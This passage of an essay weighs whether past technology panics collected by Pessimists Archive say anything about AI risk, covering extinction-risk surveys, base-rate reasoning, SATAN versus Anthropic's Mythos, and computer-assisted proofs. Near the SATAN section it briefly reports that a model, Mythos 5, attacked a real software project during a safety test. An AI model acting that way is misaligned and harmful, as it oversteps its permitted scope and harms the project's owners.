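The other objection was to the Archive's statement that "technological stasis is almost never the answer". The commenter agreed that this was true of stopping all progress, but thought that people could do without progress in a few exceptionally dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If AI is very dangerous, the commenter argued, people could pause it until safety work catches up and meanwhile carry on with fusion reactors and organ printing.

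This answers the post as written, since hardly any AI-safety advocate wants to halt technology in general. But AI is harder to give up than a bomb. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, and McKenzie replied that the delay would kill people who could have been saved by drugs discovered with AI's help. Anyone who wants a pause has to accept some loss of that kind. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which neither the post nor its readers estimate.

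### The "10 percent chance of extinction"

The Daily Beast's opinion piece *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) centres on an estimate. Anslow almost certainly wrote it, since he writes for the site and the text includes a tweet from the Archive's account. It probably dates from autumn 2023, because it mentions a recent Senate meeting on AI with Bill Gates and Elon Musk, which took place on 13 September.

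The article accuses well-known critics of social media of switching to AI because they were losing their audience to more frightening voices, such as Yudkowsky's. Its main target is Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and appeared in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Harris claimed in the film that "no one ever said this about the bicycle", but the Archive's collection includes past warnings about bicycles.

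Some of the attack is unfair. A person who worried about social media can also have good reasons to worry about AI, regardless of how that affects their career. The article also says Yudkowsky called for "theoretical nuclear strikes on server farms" in Time, but the passage McKenzie quotes from Time is about an airstrike.

The criticism of Harris's numbers is stronger. Harris had been telling audiences that half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance of extinction. When the journalist Kara Swisher pointed out to him that the figure came from a single question with around 150 responses, Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." Weeks later he and his co-authors based a New York Times essay on that survey, asking readers to imagine boarding a plane that half its engineers had given a 10% chance of crashing. The Daily Beast adds that only 3% of the 4,271 experts contacted, and 20% of those who took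 part, "answered the question at all".

Only a random fifth of the 2022 survey's 738 respondents were asked the question. The rest didn't refuse to answer, as that wording suggests. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the head of the research project that ran the survey, explains that the project puts most questions to a random subset of respondents so that it can ask more questions in total. A fifth is a small sample, but its members didn't opt in because they cared about extinction.

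The article missed a better criticism. The 2022 survey asked about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in three ways, and the median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%. Harris used the 10%, which came from a question about extinction through human inability to control AI. That can't be more likely than extinction from advances in AI of any kind, yet the median for the broader question was 5%. The researchers who responded evidently had only a rough probability in mind.

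AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered to pay them and didn't mention risk in the invitation. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part, and nearly all answered some version of the extinction question. The median answer was again 5% on most versions and 10% on one. It was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so an influx of worried researchers can't explain the result.

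The number is still shaky. The question covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and AI Impacts acknowledges that many respondents may not have meant literal extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. Wording can also affect the answers. AI Impacts cites an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", though it doubts that the effect would hold widely.

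Researchers who describe their worries in their own words rarely mention extinction. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports on a University College London survey in which respondents mostly answered an open question with misinformation, job loss and surveillance. AI Impacts criticises what appears to be the same survey for its 4% response rate. The two findings are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation first because it is already here.

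*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent figures from a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years, which is far short of extinction. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

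Harris overstated the evidence, but the larger surveys don't support the Archive's tone either. McKenzie called Yudkowsky "utterly wrong", and most researchers would agree that he is far too certain of doom. Still, the typical researcher puts the chance of the outcome Yudkowsky fears, or something close to it, at about one in twenty, which is very high for a danger that the Archive treats as superstition.

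### Who has answered the Archive

Anslow and the leading AI-safety advocates don't appear to have debated directly. Neither Yudkowsky nor Harris appears to have published a reply to the pieces about them. Most of the direct responses come from readers in the comments, some of whom agree with Pessimists Archive. One commented on its Kaczynski post that fears of existential risk shouldn't overwhelm awareness of AI's "existential opportunities".

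The nearest thing to a direct exchange involves the psychologist Steven Pinker, an admirer of the Archive. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying such debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and invited Alexander to answer his arguments in writing. Alexander (2026) did so on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, where he called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

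Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The Archive's 2023 pieces would have benefited from that distinction. McKenzie wrote that everyone who signed the letter calling for a six-month pause should be ashamed, and noted in the same paragraph that Yudkowsky thought the letter didn't go far enough.

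## Whether past false alarms are evidence about AI

Written as a list of premises, the argument behind Anslow's clippings goes roughly like this:

1. New technologies regularly cause public alarm.
2. Those alarms proved unfounded.
3. Today's fears about AI resemble them.
4. So today's fears about AI deserve little weight.

The first premise is well supported, largely by the clippings. The second is true in many cases but not all. The third is true at least of how the fears sound. But the conclusion also requires a reason to think that people's reactions to a technology are evidence about the technology itself.

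### Why the panics look alike

Anslow gives part of that reason in his interviews. The Rational Optimist Society advertises one as covering a "Three P's" framework that "predicts every tech panic in history". Another is about "seven deadly cynics" who hold back new technology and why fear-mongers "never pay for being wrong". A summary on Audible lists four archetypes instead, and the blame falls on elites who panic whenever a technology threatens the status quo.

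This is a better argument than the clippings alone. If established trades and elites gain from raising alarms and lose nothing by it, they will raise them about nearly everything, and the alarms will carry little information. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, similarly suggested as a rule of thumb that most threats "drummed up by people who stand to gain" from them never materialise.

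The rule is sensible, but it doesn't fit everyone who worries about AI. Another commenter pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, senior researchers who have warned about the field in which they made their reputations. It would be odd to describe them as an old trade defending itself against AI. The rule also applies to people who benefit when the public isn't worried about AI, such as investors in AI companies, and optimists too face few consequences for being wrong.

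Anslow also speaks of a "Frankenstein fallacy" and, with Tracinski, of a "Black Mirror fallacy", named after the television series about technology going wrong. Both terms presumably mean treating a frightening story as a forecast. That criticism is fair for fears people picked up from films, but not for fears based on how AI systems behave in tests.

Anslow takes one AI fear seriously. The society's summary doesn't name it, though the Archive's post on Kaczynski suggests it may be the fear of a small elite controlling powerful AI. Whichever fear it is, he can't have distinguished it from the others by comparing them with old panics, because it has plenty of precedents too. He must have judged it on its merits, and the other fears should be judged the same way.

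In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Grady and Castro (2023) turn the pattern into a model with four stages. At first, few people know about the new tool and fears are low. Then alarmists notice it, and politicians, threatened industries and journalists spread the alarm until only the most outrageous claims get attention. Fears subside as the public uses the tool and likes it. Finally, everyone moves on, and the alarmists find something else. Grady and Castro conclude that legislators should hold off on any law aimed directly at generative AI until the hysteria passes.

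Their own cases don't fit this advice very well. Printing reached Europe in the 15th century, but they date the height of hysteria over novels to between 1863 and 1897. If a cycle can take more than four hundred years, a legislator can't use it to decide how long to wait. They also say that an alarmed Wired article from 2000, "Why The Future Doesn't Need Us", gave way to a more measured piece eight years later, but the later title, "Why the Future Still Needs Us A While Longer", isn't much of a retraction.

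Recorded music fits the pattern of false alarms even less well. Grady and Castro say musicians' fears for their jobs were "clearly unfounded" by 1942 because recordings had not replaced live shows. But they cite a study from that year which found that records filled 55.9% of the music time on 796 American radio stations, and much of the musicians' union's worry was about radio work. The union banned its members from recording and ended the ban in return for royalties, so acting on the alarm also earned its members some money.

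They concede that the composer John Philip Sousa, who thought recordings would ruin singing, raised a legitimate question about copying music without paying its composer. Congress gave composers a right to such payment in 1909. Sousa's prediction about singing was poor, but someone who had dismissed his whole essay as stage two of a cycle would have missed his valid complaint about payment.

### What an alarm is worth

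A made-up example shows how much an alarm can tell us. Nobody has measured the real rates, but suppose that 5% of new technologies are dangerous, and that people raise an alarm about 95% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. Out of 2,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous, and 95 of those cause alarm. The other 1,900 are harmless, but 1,710 of those cause alarm too. Someone who hears an alarm should therefore put the chance of danger at 95 in 1,805, or about 5.3%.

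So the alarm has raised the estimate only from 5% to 5.3%. Anslow is right that if people panic about everything, their panic is very weak evidence of danger. But alarm would be evidence of safety only if people raised it more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones, and the Archive gives no reason to believe they do. Audible's summary of Anslow's views depends on something like this when it calls elite fear "a powerful sign of progress".

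A lack of alarm would be stronger evidence. In the example, only 195 technologies cause no alarm, and five of those are dangerous, so the chance of danger falls to about 2.6%.

The result depends almost entirely on the starting figure of 5%. Someone who starts at 50% ends up at about 51%, and no number of newspaper clippings about other people's fears will bring the two estimates together. To resolve the difference, people have to look at AI itself. Alexander's readers reached a similar conclusion about a well-known, probably fake quotation in which Plato complains about the young. One of them wrote that if elders always complain, "we need proper metrics rather than just elders' impressions" to find out how the young are doing.

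Some alarms are also better evidence than others. Suppose the people who know a technology best warn about half of the dangerous technologies and only a tenth of the harmless ones. Their warning would then raise the chance of danger from the same 5% to about 21%. Experts may warn about more than a tenth of harmless technologies, since Norbert Wiener knew machines as well as anyone and still got the employment forecast wrong. But the example shows why it matters who is worried, which is easy to forget when a collection puts a bishop's letter about bicycles next to an engineer's worry about engines.

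Alexander calls this sort of reasoning the "coffeepocalypse" argument, because one example of it is that rulers once feared coffee and no disaster followed. Anslow also uses this example, and credits coffee with helping to set off the Enlightenment. Alexander wonders whether people who argue this way have in mind a principle that "most technologies don't go wrong". That would be a real argument, because it bears on the starting figure, but the single example of coffee can't establish it. Alexander also notes that many prophecies of mass death have come true, including those of the Second World War and AIDS. A reader replied that nobody predicted either far enough ahead to count as a long-term forecast, which is a reasonable objection to those examples.

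### The alarms that aren't in the Archive

The Archive has hundreds of examples and the coffee argument has only one, but neither can supply a failure rate. Pessimists Archive collects moral panics, which excludes warnings that came true. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. It did, and governments eventually banned it for that reason. Henderson is one answer to Alan Jacobs, who asked where the people who correctly predicted a bad outcome were. A collection of false alarms can reasonably leave Henderson out, but if every alarm in it proves false, that shows only how the examples were chosen.

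Some alarms look false because people acted on them. In the late 1990s, engineers feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000 (the Y2K problem), and companies spent heavily on repairs. Little went wrong, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that people now cite Y2K as a time when experts were wrong. Another reader, who estimated that about half of small businesses had done nothing, had expected serious damage and was surprised when those businesses were mostly fine too. A third suggested that they may have used software its makers had already repaired. Even with hindsight, it's hard to say how much of the Y2K alarm was false.

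Other warnings came true by the standards of the people who gave them. In the 15th century the abbot Johannes Trithemius defended scribes against the printing press, and the scribes' trade did die out. Critics of cheap books feared that people without status or training would gain influence by writing, and such people did. Grady and Castro count this among the overblown fears because hardly anyone now minds the result. That is a good answer for printing, since people today don't have to share the values of those who gave the warnings.

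It is less comforting as a promise about AI. A technology can change what people approve of, so later approval doesn't show that earlier critics were wrong to fear a loss. Someone who fears that children will stop learning to write wouldn't feel much better on hearing that their grandchildren won't care. If AI caused human extinction, no later generation would exist to approve of it.

No one would survive to record a warning of extinction that came true. Every surviving newspaper archive will contain only failed ones, whether past technologies carried no risk of ending humanity or a small one that people were lucky to escape. The absence of fulfilled extinction warnings from the Archive is therefore almost worthless as evidence. It doesn't follow that the risk is high. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, there should also be many disasters that killed a large part of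 humanity and left witnesses, and historians could look for those.

### Which past cases count

Anyone who argues from history has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases to compare with the new one. The Archive mostly compares AI with things like bicycles, novels and the Walkman, which almost never hurt anyone on a large scale. Someone who compares it with nuclear weapons will start from a much higher estimate of the danger. One of Alexander's readers saw the same problem in arguments about the war in Ukraine, where the West's best policy seems to depend on whether the war reminds you of 1914 or 1939.

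Anslow could fairly reply that worried people always treat their own worry as a special case. Wiener did so when he explained why Samuel Butler's failure didn't count. But optimists also choose which past cases to compare AI with, and neither side can settle the matter by calling its own choice normal.

It is better to ask why the earlier technologies turned out to be harmless, and whether the same reason applies to AI. Bicycles and novels, for example, do nothing until someone rides or reads them. When machines did cause harm, it was usually slow or local enough for people to notice and change the machine or the law. A chatbot that helps with homework is fairly similar to these technologies, so the slide rule and the calculator may be good guides to it, but an AI agent that works for days without supervision is much less similar. The Archive's method could therefore be sound for one fear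 about AI and useless for another, even when both are about the same model.

### SATAN and Mythos

In its June 2026 post, Pessimists Archive compares Anthropic's model Mythos with SATAN, a program that scanned networks for security weaknesses. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN free to everyone on 5 April 1995. They hoped network administrators would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks before hackers broke in.

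Paul Cubbage of the research firm Dataquest compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, thought the internet would soon be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". Even Farmer expected "serious damage to some people". He lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the program. People downloaded it more than 10,000 times within weeks. A month after the release, Parker admitted to the Los Angeles Times that his predictions had not come true yet, and they never did. Joshua Quittner of Time magazine had correctly compared the fuss to an earlier, unfounded scare about a computer virus.

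Anslow acknowledges that the internet didn't become as secure as Farmer and Venema had hoped. When Farmer used SATAN to audit thousands of websites in 1996, he found many unpatched weaknesses. Evidently not everyone used the scanner, even though it was free. This counts against the suggestion that every administrator should get Mythos, although Anslow points out that Mythos, unlike SATAN, can also repair what it finds.

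A larger difference is that Mythos can write attacks as well as find weaknesses. SATAN looked for kinds of weakness that experts already knew about, and reported them without exploiting them. An attacker still had to work out how to break in, and an administrator who fixed everything on SATAN's list had nothing more to fear from it.

Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. That supports Anslow's suspicion that some of the alarm was exaggerated. It also weakens the comparison with SATAN, because SATAN found flaws and Mythos's clear improvement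 was in exploiting them.

Anslow complains that Mythos will stay, in Farmer's phrase, like "magic swords" in the hands of "the computer gods". This was already a little out of date when he published it on 17 June, because Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Neither Farmer nor Parker had proposed anything like these safeguards, because nobody could build a scanner that judged who was using it and why.

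The internet still works in late 2026, so a new prediction like Parker's would have been wrong so far. But in July a later version, Mythos 5, attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. People worried about who would get hold of SATAN, but they never had to worry that it would pick a target itself, so the 1995 clippings aren't evidence about that problem.

### Typewriters and supercomputers

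Two shorter posts are about governments that control machines. Pessimists Archive's *Remember Typewriter Licenses?* describes Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu, where from 1983 typewriter owners needed a police licence and had to hand over a sample of their machine's type, apparently so that the police could trace leaflets critical of the government. The post recommends this history to people debating language models. The history is a good warning about why a government might want to license a writing tool, but it doesn't help us judge whether AI is dangerous, since the regime was right that typewriters threatened it.

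The other post, Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, is about the Power Mac G4 of 1999. The computer could do more than a billion calculations a second, which put it over a limit in American export rules, and Apple advertised it as a weapon. By 2024 an iPhone was about 2,000 times as fast. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Anslow suggests that people may one day laugh at that order too, adding, "Assuming AI hasn't killed us all by then."

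The old limit was on a computer's speed, while Biden's was on the total amount of calculation used to train a model. At a billion calculations a second, a Power Mac would need about three billion years to reach Biden's limit. Still, Anslow was right that a fixed number would become outdated. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, so the threshold would have missed them. That is an argument for better rules, or for none, but it isn't evidence that the models are safe. Business Insider's *Apple once faced a US export control on its 'supercomputer.'* retold the Apple story in June 2026, after Anthropic triggered export controls too.

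### The four-colour theorem

The October 2026 post, *The 1st Time Machines Mogged Mathematicians* ("mogged" is slang for outclassed), is about the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. Pessimists Archive recalls the "fierce debate among mathematicians" when a computer helped to prove it in 1976, and invites readers to see the same thing happening with AI.

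There are infinitely many maps, so nobody can check them one at a time. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a finite list of cases, which Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, puts at 1,834 configurations. The list was still far too long for a person to check, so they had a computer do it. This took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

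If the critics feared that the proof was wrong, it was a false alarm. In 2005 mathematicians confirmed the proof in Coq, a language in which a computer checks every step. But the mathematician William Thurston, in a passage that jasonhong quotes in an online forum, thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about correctness. He thought mathematicians wanted "human understanding of a proof". That complaint still applies. Cook writes that fifty years later there is still no proof that lets a reader see why four colours are enough.

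Mathematicians kept thinking about the theorem after it was proved by computer, which gives the Archive's view some support. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that a new proof has given them important insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines used to represent such maps. If AI proves a theorem in a way nobody finds illuminating, people may well keep looking for a better proof, as they did after 1976.

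But in 1976 people had the ideas and the computer did the checking. A related problem shows how much that has changed. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was at least four and at most seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four, using a network of 1,581 points that needs at least five. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that five are too few as well.

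In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) describes first assuming that the AI had done a clever search for a bigger network, which would have repeated the 1976 approach with a faster computer. Instead, the AI proved that if the plane had a five-colouring, it would also have a better-behaved one, called weak measurable, and then proved that no weak measurable five-colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but using them to settle the question for every colouring was new. Gasarch writes that searching had reached its limits and the problem needed a new approach, which the AI found. A computer then checked the proof.

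So the comparison holds for the old complaint about understanding but not for the new one about who does the mathematics. Lemire (2026), in *The four-colour theorem was only the start*, also connects the two events while discussing an open letter from mathematicians unhappy with OpenAI. He understands their main argument to be that mathematicians are a community that trains young people. He asks whether a very smart 17-year-old would still choose to study mathematics after watching AI solve hard problems. In 1976 a teenager could answer yes quite easily, because the computer could check Appel and Haken's cases but could not have devised their proof.
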